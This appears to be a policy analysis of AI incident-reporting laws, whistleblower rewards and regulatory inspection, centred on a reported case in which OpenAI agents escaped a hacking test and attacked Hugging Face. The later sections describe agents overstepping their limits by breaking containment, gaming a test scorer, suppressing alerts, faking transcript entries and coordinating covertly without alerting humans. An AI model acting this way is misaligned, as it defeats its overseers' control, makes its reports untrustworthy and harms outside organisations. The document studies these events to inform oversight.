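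| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 and Labor Code | Staff who handle critical safety risks; other employees for violations of law only | Danger from a catastrophic risk; violations of law | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers and certain colleagues |
| New York's general law | Employees and contractors | Violations of law; substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | Supervisors and public bodies |
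| EU directive | Workers, contractors, applicants and connected relatives | Breaches of the AI Act | The company, authorities and sometimes the public |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not passed) | Current and former employees and contractors | Violations of federal law, security lapses and neglected dangers | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress and managers |

### Should regulators pay for tips?

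None of these laws pays anybody for coming forward. They are meant to reduce L, or to compensate for it afterwards in court. Beri and Baker would also add a reward to the other side of the formula, modelled on the SEC's programme, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money collected because of their tips.

The evidence that money brings people forward is fairly good. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed 41% of healthcare frauds, against 14% of frauds in other industries. Healthcare companies bill the government, so staff who expose fraud there can often claim a share of what the government recovers under the False Claims Act. Other differences between industries may account for some of the gap. *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Berger and Lee, 2022) studied the SEC's programme of paying for tips, which was set up by a 2010 law. It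 compared companies for which paid tips were new with companies that similar state laws already covered, and estimated that the programme cut the likelihood of accounting fraud by 12% to 22%.

Beri and Baker's cases provide little evidence on whether rewards encourage people to speak up, because only four of the 30 whistleblowers used a procedure that could have paid them. But they cite a review of experiments, which found that rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing.

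The SEC's model fits AI badly in one respect, because it pays whistleblowers a share of the penalty and some of the worst AI dangers carry no penalty. Even if a developer broke SB 53, a 30% share of the maximum $1 million penalty would be $300,000, paid only if the case succeeded, and the whistleblower might be giving up $2 million in shares. The SEC pays out only when sanctions exceed $1 million, so under its rules a single SB 53 violation would earn nothing. Beri and Baker suggest an AI programme might need to pay a higher percentage than the SEC does, but insist that the reward stay below the penalty. Otherwise an employee and her employer could agree to break the law, pay the fine and split the profit. A reward large enough to offset a $2 million loss would therefore first require higher penalties.

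Alternatively, the government could compensate whistleblowers for their losses, whatever the size of the fine. The Bloomberg Government opinion article *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* argues that whistleblowers should be able to recover their losses, and calls California's imperfect law the strongest among the states. Compensation would suit dangers that break no law, because there is no fine to share. Officials would then need another way to judge whether a report deserved compensation, such as whether it led the developer to change its practices.

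Some insiders may already qualify for a reward. If a developer sold a model to the government on false claims about safety testing, the False Claims Act might apply. If it misled investors about safety while selling shares to the public, the SEC's whistleblower program might apply. Both routes require deception in a sale or investment, so neither would have helped the engineer on June 27.

Critics of rewards worry about false tips. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 fiscal year and gave awards to 47 people. Most of the tips were probably useless, and two people submitted more than 14,000 of them, according to the SEC's annual report. Beri and Baker argue that the concern should be how often false tips succeed. Companies have little reason to obey the law if innocent ones are fined almost as often as guilty ones, but a tip that officials discard doesn't harm the company, though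 it still takes up officials' time. Critics say the SEC's 30 to 50 staff for this work are far too few. An AI office would hear from a much smaller workforce, though each tip might take a specialist days to check.

Financial rewards could also deter people who would have spoken up on principle. Beri and Baker cite experiments with conflicting results on this. They also describe a survey of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers who had sued under the False Claims Act and could claim a share of the money recovered. The motives these whistleblowers mentioned most were integrity, justice and altruism, which suggests that people can still act on principle when a reward is available, though this evidence is self-reported.

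A reward may tempt staff to go straight to the government when the company could have fixed the problem faster. If an agent were escaping its test environment, calling the security team would help far more than writing to the attorney general. The SEC has reported that most of the insiders it rewarded had first raised their concerns internally. Its rules encourage this by dating a tip from the day the employee told the company, provided she reports to the SEC within 120 days. An AI programme could copy the rule with a much shorter deadline. It would also need to discourage staff from waiting for a violation, and the likely reward, to grow. In Beri and Baker's sample, ongoing wrongdoing typically lasted about three years.

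Leaked secrets are the most serious problem with whistleblower rewards in AI. A report that a filter fails to block questions about pathogens might contain the very prompts that get round it, and evidence about a training run might be very valuable to a rival. A reward gives staff a reason to copy such files, and a state attorney general's portal is a tempting target for anyone who wants them. A programme could reduce this risk by paying only for tips to one secure office and by refusing rewards to people who take more than they need. Often they would not need to take anything. An engineer can tell an official which log to request, and for which week, without handing over any weights, code or prompts, and the official can then obtain the log if the law lets her demand it.

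## What must developers report themselves, and what escapes the duty?

An official can only ask for the right log if somebody has told her about it. The developer is in a better position to tell her than any single employee, because it holds the alerts, the test records and the messages between its staff. California already requires frontier developers to report certain events, and New York and Illinois will do the same from January 2027.

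All three states call a reportable event a "critical safety incident" and define it identically. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, because developers will run their most advanced models in these states as well as the rest of the country. Any gap in the definition would therefore be more or less national too.

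### What counts as a critical safety incident

The definition covers breaches involving model weights, catastrophes, losses of control, and deception by a model. The first three count only if somebody or something has been harmed.

Developers must report unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, including theft or tampering, only if it results in death or bodily injury. A foreign intelligence service could therefore copy a model and study it for years without the developer having to report it. If the service injured someone using the copy, the developer would have to report the theft, but would first have to link the injury to it.

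AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the act in an archive of AI laws, shows that the whistleblower chapter of the same law uses a broader definition, which also counts breaches of model weights that damage property. That definition only helps determine which employees are protected, so the company doesn't have to tell the state about a breach that damages only property.

A catastrophe means harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has come true, so it must involve more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Officials would hardly need a report to learn of harm on that scale, but they might need one to learn that an AI model had contributed, since the developer's logs could be the only evidence.

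Loss of control is reportable if it causes death or bodily injury, even a single broken arm. A runaway agent that destroyed $900 million worth of a bank's records without hurting anyone would not be reportable on this ground, and the damage would also fall short of the $1 billion needed for a catastrophe.

Deception is the only kind of incident that requires no harm. It counts only if the model deceived its developer to get round the company's controls or monitoring, did so outside an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour, and did so in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

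An earlier version of SB 53 would have covered more incidents. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists the amendments that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. One limited some kinds of incident to those that actually result in harm, and another cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

### Why the Hugging Face attack fell below the threshold

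OpenAI's models broke into another company without being told to. The attack injured no one, caused far less than $1 billion in damage and did not involve the theft of a frontier model's weights, so OpenAI had a duty to report it only if it counted as deception.

Soon after the attack, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined the elements of that category in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, since the agents got round its restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. On another reading, the agents had used every available means to solve the task, and there was no public evidence that they had tried to hide it. Such evidence appeared in August. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the research group METR found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which makes the case for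 deception considerably stronger.

Commentators disagree about whether the exception for evaluations covers OpenAI's test. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes this kind of test, while Arnold and Llerena think it arguably does not. The wording supports Arnold and Llerena, because the exception applies to an evaluation designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure how well its models could hack a set of targets in a closed environment.

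The hardest element to satisfy is the increase in catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face attack involved an unsupervised cyberattack and an escape from the developer's control, both of which are on the law's list of routes to catastrophe. But the law also requires a foreseeable risk of mass casualties or enormous damage, and Arnold and Llerena consider this attack quite remote from such an outcome. They also point out that most improvements in a model's abilities increase the harm it could do. If greater ability were enough, almost any deception by a more capable model would be reportable.

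Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The definition supports Snow's conclusion on injury and damage. His conclusion on deception is more debatable, and he gave it more than two weeks before OpenAI and METR published their detailed accounts. A court might disagree with him, but one may never have to decide, because California's November lawsuit relies on other laws.

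State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. Governor Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. It would have required developers to report a critical failure of their controls even if no one was injured, but only if the failure demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. OpenAI could therefore have raised much the same argument about degree.

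Under SB 53, the developer first decides which incidents are reportable, and officials normally see only those. Arnold and Llerena object that companies and officials often can't tell whether an incident involved deception or increased the danger until somebody has investigated it. A report is meant to start that investigation, so a company should not have to know the answer before filing.

Some later incidents may come closer to the definition. In October, OpenAI disclosed that some agents could suppress alerts. These agents were in ordinary internal use, so the exception for evaluations would not obviously apply. OpenAI could still argue that the agents had not deceived anyone or that the risk of a catastrophe had not increased. Mission Local also mentions a Reuters report that tied OpenAI to a May incident in which agents hijacked a German website. SB 53 did not cover that incident either.

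### Deadlines and contents

California gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, and the period can start earlier. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, it starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough facts to reasonably believe so. Illinois uses only the reasonable-belief test. A company can't gain time in either state by putting off a formal conclusion.

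If the Hugging Face attack had been reportable in all three states, and the reporting period had started when OpenAI realised its role on July 20, the deadlines would have been July 23 in New York and Illinois and August 4 in California. OpenAI announced its role on July 21, so it would have met all three. A shorter deadline would have made little difference, since officials most needed to hear about the signs in May and June.

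If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Because most critical safety incidents begin with an injury or a disaster, the rule mainly covers danger that continues after somebody has been hurt. It would not require a developer to report a user who seems to be planning a shooting.

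The reports also don't have to contain much. California requires no more information from a developer than from a member of the public, and the description of what happened can be short. The developer may amend its report if it learns more, but doesn't have to. OpenAI could have covered the July attack in a few sentences, without mentioning that staff had seen forbidden internet access in May or that on-call staff had let the test continue after the alert on June 27.

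Arnold and Llerena list questions that such a report would leave open, including how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions the models had, whether OpenAI had seen anything similar before, and how long it took to detect and stop the attack. They want officials to have investigative powers, because nobody can write a form in advance that covers all the right questions about an unfamiliar event. New York comes closest to giving officials such powers. Its office may consider requiring more information after a critical safety incident, and may make rules to require it.

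In Illinois, developers send reports to the attorney general as well as the emergency management agency, so a developer that reports breaking its own safety framework is telling an office that could prosecute it.

Only large developers face a civil penalty for failing to report. The maximum is $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois. A laboratory that has trained a frontier model but earns less than $500 million a year has the same duty to report, yet the attorney general cannot fine it under any of the three laws.

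### Europe's broader definition

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

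In the EU, nobody has to show that more than 50 people were at risk or that the developer lost control. If a European teenager died by suicide after months of conversations like Adam Raine's, the provider might have to report it. In California, the provider would not have to report such a death, for the same reasons that would probably have excluded the Tumbler Ridge attack.

Much depends on how "indirectly" is interpreted. A company could argue that a death had many causes and that the chatbot was not among them, and it would usually hold the best evidence. The definition also covers near misses poorly. An agent that escapes but does no damage has not led to any of the listed harms, and it is unclear whether stolen credentials and copied datasets count as "serious harm to property".

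The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the Act, fills part of this gap. Signatories, including OpenAI, agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models within five days of learning of the model's involvement. Other initial deadlines range from two days for disruption of critical infrastructure to 10 days for a death and 15 for serious harm to health. Signatories must then send updates and a final report. They must also include a root cause analysis and any relevant patterns they have noticed, such as near misses. The AI Office should therefore learn far more from a European report than Cal OES would from a Californian one.

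The code's wording appears to cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face. But the Act's duties apply to models on the EU market, and one of the models involved was unreleased, so OpenAI could dispute how far those duties applied. The AI Office also had no power to enforce them until August 2, two weeks after the attack became public. According to KQED, OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had been in contact with law enforcement and other government authorities, but did not name them.

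| | Reportable harm or event | Usual deadline | Who receives the report | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Cal OES | $1 million |
| New York (from 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Office within the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois (from 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million |
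| European Union | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Reports on a schedule

Large developers must send the states quarterly summaries of risk from internal use of their models. These summaries could in principle reveal a danger before a developer releases the model and before anyone is hurt.

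The duty applies to "any" assessment the developer has made, so a company that has not assessed the risk has nothing to summarise. The company must publish and follow a framework that describes how it assesses risk from internal use, but it writes the framework itself. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies have a reason to make risk assessments less rigorous, or to skip them, if a duty to report begins only with an assessment and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments.

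The events at OpenAI show how little a summary might reveal. A summary covering April to June 2026 would have been due around the time of the attack, after agents had reached the internet in May and set off an alert in June. Officials would have read about these events only if OpenAI had made an assessment that took them into account. The leaders who dealt with the July 5 incident did not know about the agents' message board, so the people writing the summary might not have known either.

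California lets the developer replace the three-month schedule with another reasonable one by giving written notice, whereas New York's office must agree to the change. New York's office may also share the summaries of internal-use assessments with other government bodies. California's provision on sharing reports covers critical safety incidents and employees' disclosures but does not mention the summaries, which only staff with a specific need to know may see. Arnold and Llerena find such limits confusing because internal-use assessments are perhaps the most likely source of information about national security threats, which the federal government is better equipped to handle.

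New York will also require registration. From January 2027, large developers will need a current disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement names the company, its offices, its main owners and three people who can answer officials' questions. As in Illinois, officials will publish the names of developers that have filed. Developers must renew the statement every two years (every year in Illinois), and sooner if the facts change.

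Officials can use a register to see whom to call, but it relies on companies to come forward, and outsiders can't easily check how much computation went into an unreleased model. The statutory list doesn't cover the models themselves, what a company uses them for internally, or whether any have escaped a test, though New York's office can demand additional information. A company that fails to file can be fined $1,000 a day, or $365,000 over a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of even the smallest "large" developer.

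### When is it worth confessing?

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows how a lower penalty for those who report can encourage confession without making offences much cheaper. Suppose a violation carries a $1 million penalty and officials have a 20% chance of discovering it. A developer that stays silent would pay $200,000 on average. If it could report and pay $190,000 for certain, confessing would be cheaper.

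The discount barely weakens deterrence, because a developer considering the violation faces an expected cost of $190,000 instead of $200,000. Officials no longer have to search for violations that companies report, and the companies face a known penalty instead of an uncertain one.

But the discount works only because officials might have found the violation anyway. If their chance of finding it fell to 2%, a silent developer would expect to pay $20,000, so a reduced penalty of $190,000 wouldn't persuade it to report. If the chance were zero, any penalty would be too high. Self-reporting can therefore save a regulator some inspections, but it can't replace them.

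An incident can cost a frontier developer more than the fine. Suppose reporting one would lead to a $1 million penalty for breaking the company's own framework and another $4 million in lawsuits, delays and lost customers. If the company hid the incident and officials found out, it would pay $2 million in penalties, because failing to report is a second violation, and perhaps $8 million in other costs, because customers and judges dislike cover-ups. If the chance of discovery is p, hiding the incident costs p × $10 million on average, while reporting it costs $5 million. The company will therefore report only if p is above 50%.

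Waiving the penalty for companies that report would reduce the cost of a report to $4 million. The company would then report if the chance of discovery were above 40% instead of 50%, so the waiver would change its decision only if the chance lay between those figures. Raising the penalty for concealment would have a larger effect. If it were $20 million instead of $2 million, the expected cost of silence would be $28 million times the chance of discovery, and the company would report if that chance were above about 18%, or 14% with the waiver. These numbers are invented, but they show why waiving a $1 million fine is unlikely to matter much to a company that fears lawsuits more.

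None of the state laws promises a lower penalty for self-reporting. The attorney general may treat a prompt report as a reason for leniency, since the penalty depends on how severe the violation was, but a company can't count on that. California sued OpenAI after the company had voluntarily disclosed a good deal. Its rivals could reasonably conclude that disclosure is risky, although they could also conclude that the state had learned a lot about incidents OpenAI had not published.

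Kaplow and Shavell assume that offenders know what they have done. A frontier developer may not know, and may prefer not to. A company that installs better monitoring will find more incidents, and each one may have to be reported or may later come up in a lawsuit. If a new tool costs $1 million a year and uncovers ten incidents that cost $500,000 each to report and deal with, the company could save $6 million by not buying it. It must weigh that saving against the benefit of stopping a dangerous model early, which may be far greater. But the company bears the full cost of monitoring, while part of the benefit goes to organisations like Hugging Face.

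The laws do little to correct this. California's reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers an incident, and SB 53 sets no minimum standard of monitoring. A company must describe in its framework how it identifies critical safety incidents, but it can describe a modest effort and then comply with it. Illinois's independent auditors may help from 2028. In the version of the bill that the Illinois General Assembly published after the Senate passed it, auditors check whether a company follows its framework and the other rules in that part of the law. Incident reporting is in a separate part, so they would check whether the company looks for incidents as its framework says, but not necessarily whether it reports the ones it finds.

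When developers report nothing, officials therefore can't tell whether nothing reportable has happened, whether companies have interpreted the definition in their own favor, or whether they have stopped looking. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that none of the frontier companies had met SB 53's thresholds for a report when it passed. She added that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law.

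### Can a report about five companies be anonymous?

The public cannot request incident reports from any of the three states. Officials must produce a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated" information about the incidents they have reviewed. California's first is due in January 2027, New York's in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. These yearly reports go to the governor and legislators and must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. According to the California committee's analysis of SB 53, the reports will not reveal which developer an incident concerns.

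Anonymity is easy to provide in an industry with thousands of companies but hard in one with only a few. If one of five large developers reports an incident, a reader who knows nothing else has a one in five chance of guessing which, and each of the other four developers can rule itself out, leaving four candidates. Readers will be able to find the developers' names in the New York and Illinois registers.

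Any useful detail makes the guess easier. A summary describing a model that escaped from a hacking test and broke into an AI company would identify OpenAI to anyone who had read the news in July 2026. If officials removed the hacking test, the victim and the month, only "one loss of control during internal use" would remain, and other developers could learn almost nothing from it about how to prevent the next one. Even the number of incidents can be revealing. If the report lists none, readers learn that none of the five developers has reported one.

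The same problem of small numbers affects the California attorney general's yearly report on disclosures by employees, which also begins in January 2027. SB 53 forbids the attorney general to include anything that would compromise a whistleblower's confidentiality, so the report may have to be nearly empty in a year with few disclosures.

Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies could be allowed to anonymise and pool their own reports, so that regulators do not punish those that look hardest for problems. This would protect a developer better than a summary written after the state knows its name. But it would also prevent officials from asking the right company a follow-up question, which is one of their main advantages when there are so few developers. A more practical compromise might be to let officials see the names and publish them only after the developer has fixed the problem. Companies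 would lose some privacy, though probably less than they think, because readers could easily have worked out who was involved.

### How much wider should the duty be?

OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047, but since the attack they have called for a stronger SB 53, according to Mission Local. A company that has already disclosed its incidents loses little from a broader duty and gains if its rivals must disclose theirs. Even so, OpenAI's support makes it harder to argue that developers could not cope with a broader duty.

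Arnold and Llerena would make theft of weights and loss of control reportable even when they cause no harm. They would also require reports of whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced biological or hacking abilities, and failures of safety or security. They argue that because current reports are so short, the law can require more of them and keep its narrower categories for more burdensome disclosures. They would also give officials limited power to adjust the rules, so that companies could stop reporting a type of event once everyone understood it.

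A simple rule could require developers to report within 72 hours whenever a model gets out of an environment meant to contain it. A team at OpenAI saw forbidden internet access in late May, so under this rule the state might have heard about it some six weeks before the attack. But the team would first have had to recognise the access as reportable and tell the people responsible for reporting, and OpenAI had no clear rules for that. A wider duty would therefore work only if companies had a reliable way for engineers to pass such incidents to their lawyers.

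A wider duty could bring officials too many reports, depending on where the law draws the line. California says OpenAI admitted to more than 80 losses of control. If each of five developers reported 80 a year, the state would receive 400. Two officials could handle these at a day per report, and about nine could at a week per report. Either staff would be affordable. But METR found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. If every attempt were reportable, officials would face many thousands of reports and might overlook the serious ones. A rule limited to successful escapes would avoid most of this, but it would miss failed attempts that might have served as a warning.

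Keeping reports secret is a harder problem. A report filed on July 5 or 6 about the compromise of OpenAI's internal service could have described a software flaw that its maker had not yet fixed, and anyone who stole the report from a state office could have exploited the flaw. Arnold and Llerena propose that where rapid reporting would interfere with a response, a company should send only a simple notice first and the details once the event is over or when officials ask. They would keep the fast deadlines for the few incidents that need an urgent response and let companies report many of the others periodically. METR has argued that periodic reports also remove the temptation to rush an assessment just before a release.

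Too much secrecy also does harm. None of the three state laws requires a developer to notify an organisation whose systems its model has broken into. Hugging Face found the intrusion itself, but the owners of the other accounts that OpenAI's agents entered had to rely on OpenAI's promise to notify them. Arnold and Llerena want governments to be able to warn the public and vulnerable companies, and they point out that outside experts did much to explain the Hugging Face attack. A state that kept every report secret would lose that help.

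Congress could override many of the states' reporting rules. In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. According to The Next Web, the draft would override some state laws, but Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it, so the effect on state reporting rules is not yet clear. If the override covered incident reports, SB 53's reporting requirement would no longer apply, because the law yields to federal preemption, and New York would lose its power to demand more detail.

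Even without overriding state law, a federal reporting rule could leave California with fewer reports. Cal OES may let developers comply with a federal rule instead if it decides that rule is at least as strict as the state's, even if the federal rule requires no reports to California. Illinois would accept a federal substitute only if it also required independent audits. New York would also accept a federal rule, but developers would have to send its office a copy of each federal incident report when they file it.

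## What does routine inspection find that nobody reports?

Incident reports depend on a company noticing an event and deciding that the law covers it. An inspector can also read records of events that the company overlooked, misjudged or chose not to mention. No regulator is known to have routinely inspected a frontier developer, so the best evidence on how much inspectors find, and whether inspections improve companies' behavior, comes from other industries.

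### Evidence from factories and hospitals

Regulators usually visit the places that already worry them, so inspected firms may have more accidents than others because accidents attract inspectors. California's workplace safety agency avoids this problem by choosing some of its visits to dangerous industries at random. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that the agency had picked at random with 409 similar ones that it could have picked but didn't. Injury rates fell 9.4% and injury costs fell 26% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others. The study found no sign that inspected firms lost sales, cut jobs or closed more often.

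The injury figures came from workers' compensation claims. Employers' own safety logs would have been a worse measure, because an inspection may prompt an employer to keep fuller logs. The 9.4% is the added effect of an actual visit. The study can't show how much the threat of inspection achieves, because both groups faced it.

A later study of a federal programme, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), also relied on random selection. It found that serious injuries fell 9% over the five years after an inspection, and estimated that the agency could have prevented more than twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where it had most reason to expect them.

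Extra inspections achieved much less in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2018) report an experiment they ran with the state's pollution regulator on 960 plants. The regulator roughly doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen half of them. Inspectors cited more plants for violations, but compliance improved only slightly.

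Officials had targeted their ordinary visits well. Half of the plants normally saw an inspector less than once a year, while the plants that officials expected to be dirtiest might see one ten times. The random visits found fewer extreme polluters, the plants for which the regulator largely reserved its costly penalties. Using a model of how officials and plants respond to each other, Duflo and colleagues estimated that inspections chosen by officials cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That estimate is for one regulator that knew its plants, and officials with worse information would presumably gain less from choosing which plants to inspect.

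With so few frontier developers to visit, an AI regulator would need this sort of judgement mainly to decide what to read once inside. The inspector in the earlier example, who read 200 of a developer's 10,000 logs at random, had about an 18% chance of seeing at least one of the ten that recorded a serious breach. If her experience made each of those ten logs three times as likely to be among the 200 she read, the chance would rise to about 46%.

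Inspectors find violations that officials can then correct or punish, and the prospect of a visit gives companies a reason to comply beforehand. The Gujarat experiment affected the number of citations much more than it affected plants' conduct. Plants had little reason to buy cleaner equipment if a citation rarely cost them anything.

Inspectors may not need to arrive unannounced. *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (Ehlers and colleagues, 2017) tested this in 23 Danish public hospitals, of which 12 received a surprise visit and 11 knew the date in advance. Assessors checked them against 113 indicators and made about 16,000 measurements. The surprise visits found 0.6 percentage points less non-compliance, a gap small enough to be chance. Allowing for chance, surprise visits might have found at most 1.3 points more. The trial was small and the hospitals had volunteered, but a likely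 explanation is that a hospital can't train its staff or rewrite its procedures in the few days before a visit.

Surprise inspections should matter more where people can change their behaviour just for the day of the visit. Many American air quality monitors used to take a reading only one day in six, on a schedule published in advance. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, compared satellite images of the same areas and found about 1.6% less particle pollution on days when the monitors were running.

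A frontier developer could pause a risky internal experiment for the week of a visit, as polluters seem to have done for a day. Fabricating six months of convincing alert records would be much harder. An inspector who mainly wants to read old records therefore loses little by giving notice, but one who wants to see what agents are currently allowed to do should arrive unannounced.

### Inspecting without a limit to measure against

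A pollution inspector can compare a chimney sample with a legal limit, and a second inspector would get roughly the same answer. AI safety has few such limits. The state laws mostly hold a developer to its own safety framework, so an inspector can check whether a promised test took place, who approved the result and whether the published figure matches the one on file. But she has no agreed way to decide whether the test would have caught a dangerous model.

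In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an inspector with access to every file would have seen OpenAI's proxy tests for long-range autonomy and its experts' reasoning, but would still have had to decide whether they were good enough.

Without a standard, an inspector who finds something alarming may be unable to call it a violation, and a company that expects her doesn't know what to fix except its paperwork. Even where she can prove a violation, the lesson from Gujarat is that it has to cost the company something. California's $1 million maximum is small beside the European one, which for Alphabet would exceed €9 billion, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

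Regulators could already set a limit, in minutes, on the time between a serious alert and a halt to the run that caused it. Under such a limit, an inspector could have marked OpenAI's two-hour delay in September as a failure. Regulators could also require staff to give a written reason for every alert they dismiss. A company might meet these requirements without becoming much safer, since it could halt runs quickly and still train a dangerous model, but it would know in advance what inspectors would check.

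### What an inspector could examine

Five kinds of evidence would tell an inspector most about a frontier developer.

| Evidence | What it would show | What the company could hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Records of internal deployment | Which unreleased models staff use, with what permissions, and whether a risk assessment came first | Models it classes as research; changes made since it wrote the list |
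| Alert logs | What monitoring caught, who looked at it and why they closed it | Discussions in private messages |
| Test results | Skipped tests, and failures missing from published claims | Abandoned or repeated runs |
| Security controls | Who can copy model weights, and whether test environments are really sealed | Weaknesses that its own staff have found |
| Staff interviews | Events that nobody wrote down, and whether warnings reached managers | Candid answers, if employees fear for their jobs |

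She would have to check each of these against something else, because the company prepares most of it.

The list of internal models would go out of date fastest. Kwon and Casper point out that models on sale have release dates and versions because customers need stability, while staff can continuously retrain an internal model and connect it to other internal systems. One model may call on others, or launch training runs that change how later models behave. The list could be wrong within a month, and it may be unclear where one system ends and the next begins. The inspector could check the list against the company's records of computing use, since a model that hundreds of employees use all day needs many chips.

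Alert logs would let an inspector judge decisions such as the one at OpenAI on June 27 to let the hacking test continue. One such decision may be reasonable, but if staff had let the test continue in 40 cases out of 40, she would want to know whether anybody had seriously considered stopping it. The logs wouldn't include alerts that never sounded, including any that agents suppressed. She could learn something about those gaps by staging a harmless breach and timing the response, as in a fire drill.

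To find missing test results, an inspector could ask for the computer system's list of every evaluation run on a model, as well as the safety team's report. If a model passed on the ninth attempt, the list would include the eight earlier attempts. She could also repeat a few tests if she had access to the model and enough computing power to run it.

Security controls are the closest equivalent to a factory chimney that an inspector can check, since a test environment either lets an agent out or doesn't, but a checklist wouldn't be enough to find out. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI's agents discovered on June 26 how to take full control of Artifactory, the service that supplied software to their test environments. A checklist would probably have recorded Artifactory as an approved service.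 To find the flaw, the inspector would have needed people who could attack it as well as the agents did.

Interviews might have been the quickest way to learn about the agents' message board, which some OpenAI staff had seen but its leaders had not heard of. In June, an inspector could have asked engineers and managers the same question ("have you seen agents do anything they weren't supposed to be able to do?") and found the gap in knowledge by comparing their answers. If she talks to 20 people on every visit, the company has a harder time working out which of them told her.

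### Six days at OpenAI

The closest thing to such an inspection came after the Hugging Face attack. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They agreed terms with the company on July 29, received no payment from it, and published their findings on August 26.

The investigators were looking into a known incident, which made their work much easier. OpenAI could find the relevant records by searching for the address of the message board, where nearly every message began with "zz". A routine inspector in early June would not have known the address.

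OpenAI gave the three reviewers about 1.2 million entries from the message board, about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work that included the models' private reasoning, and free use of its GPT-5.6 Sol model to analyse them. The reviewers also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the unreleased model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, and they had to ask OpenAI for data because they had no direct access to its systems.

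The original plan was a two-day visit. For their first two visits, the reviewers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200, using a simple rule that selected any agent in the test that had touched the board during the period. Wijk and colleagues write that both return visits substantially deepened their understanding and led them to revise their report significantly. If the reviewers had stopped after two days, they would have relied on a sample that the company selected.

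They also tested whether the larger set was complete by taking 100 random messages from the board and searching the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Any inspector could do the same by taking an entry from one system and looking for its trace in another.

The reviewers found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had intended to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many of them had tasks that could not be solved as instructed. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be broken into through the intended flaw. The agents responded by looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer, and the reviewers think they carried out the attack mainly to learn how the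 scorer worked. Earlier commentary had assumed they were trying to get the answers.

The agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. The reviewers searched all the transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so.

The agents also falsified records. They had come to believe the scorer would read their transcripts, so they developed a way to make the transcript show one command while another ran. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained faked entries. The reviewers found only small, obvious experiments but could not rule out subtler fakes. Transcripts are an inspector's main evidence of what an agent did, and some of these were wrong even though no employee had lied.

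The reviewers also had more evidence than they could read themselves. Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens (the word fragments that a model processes). If the average were three million, each would contain more than two million words and take one person about 150 hours to read. Reading all 1,300 would take about a century of full-time work. The reviewers therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 worth of computing in six days, and checked what they could by hand.

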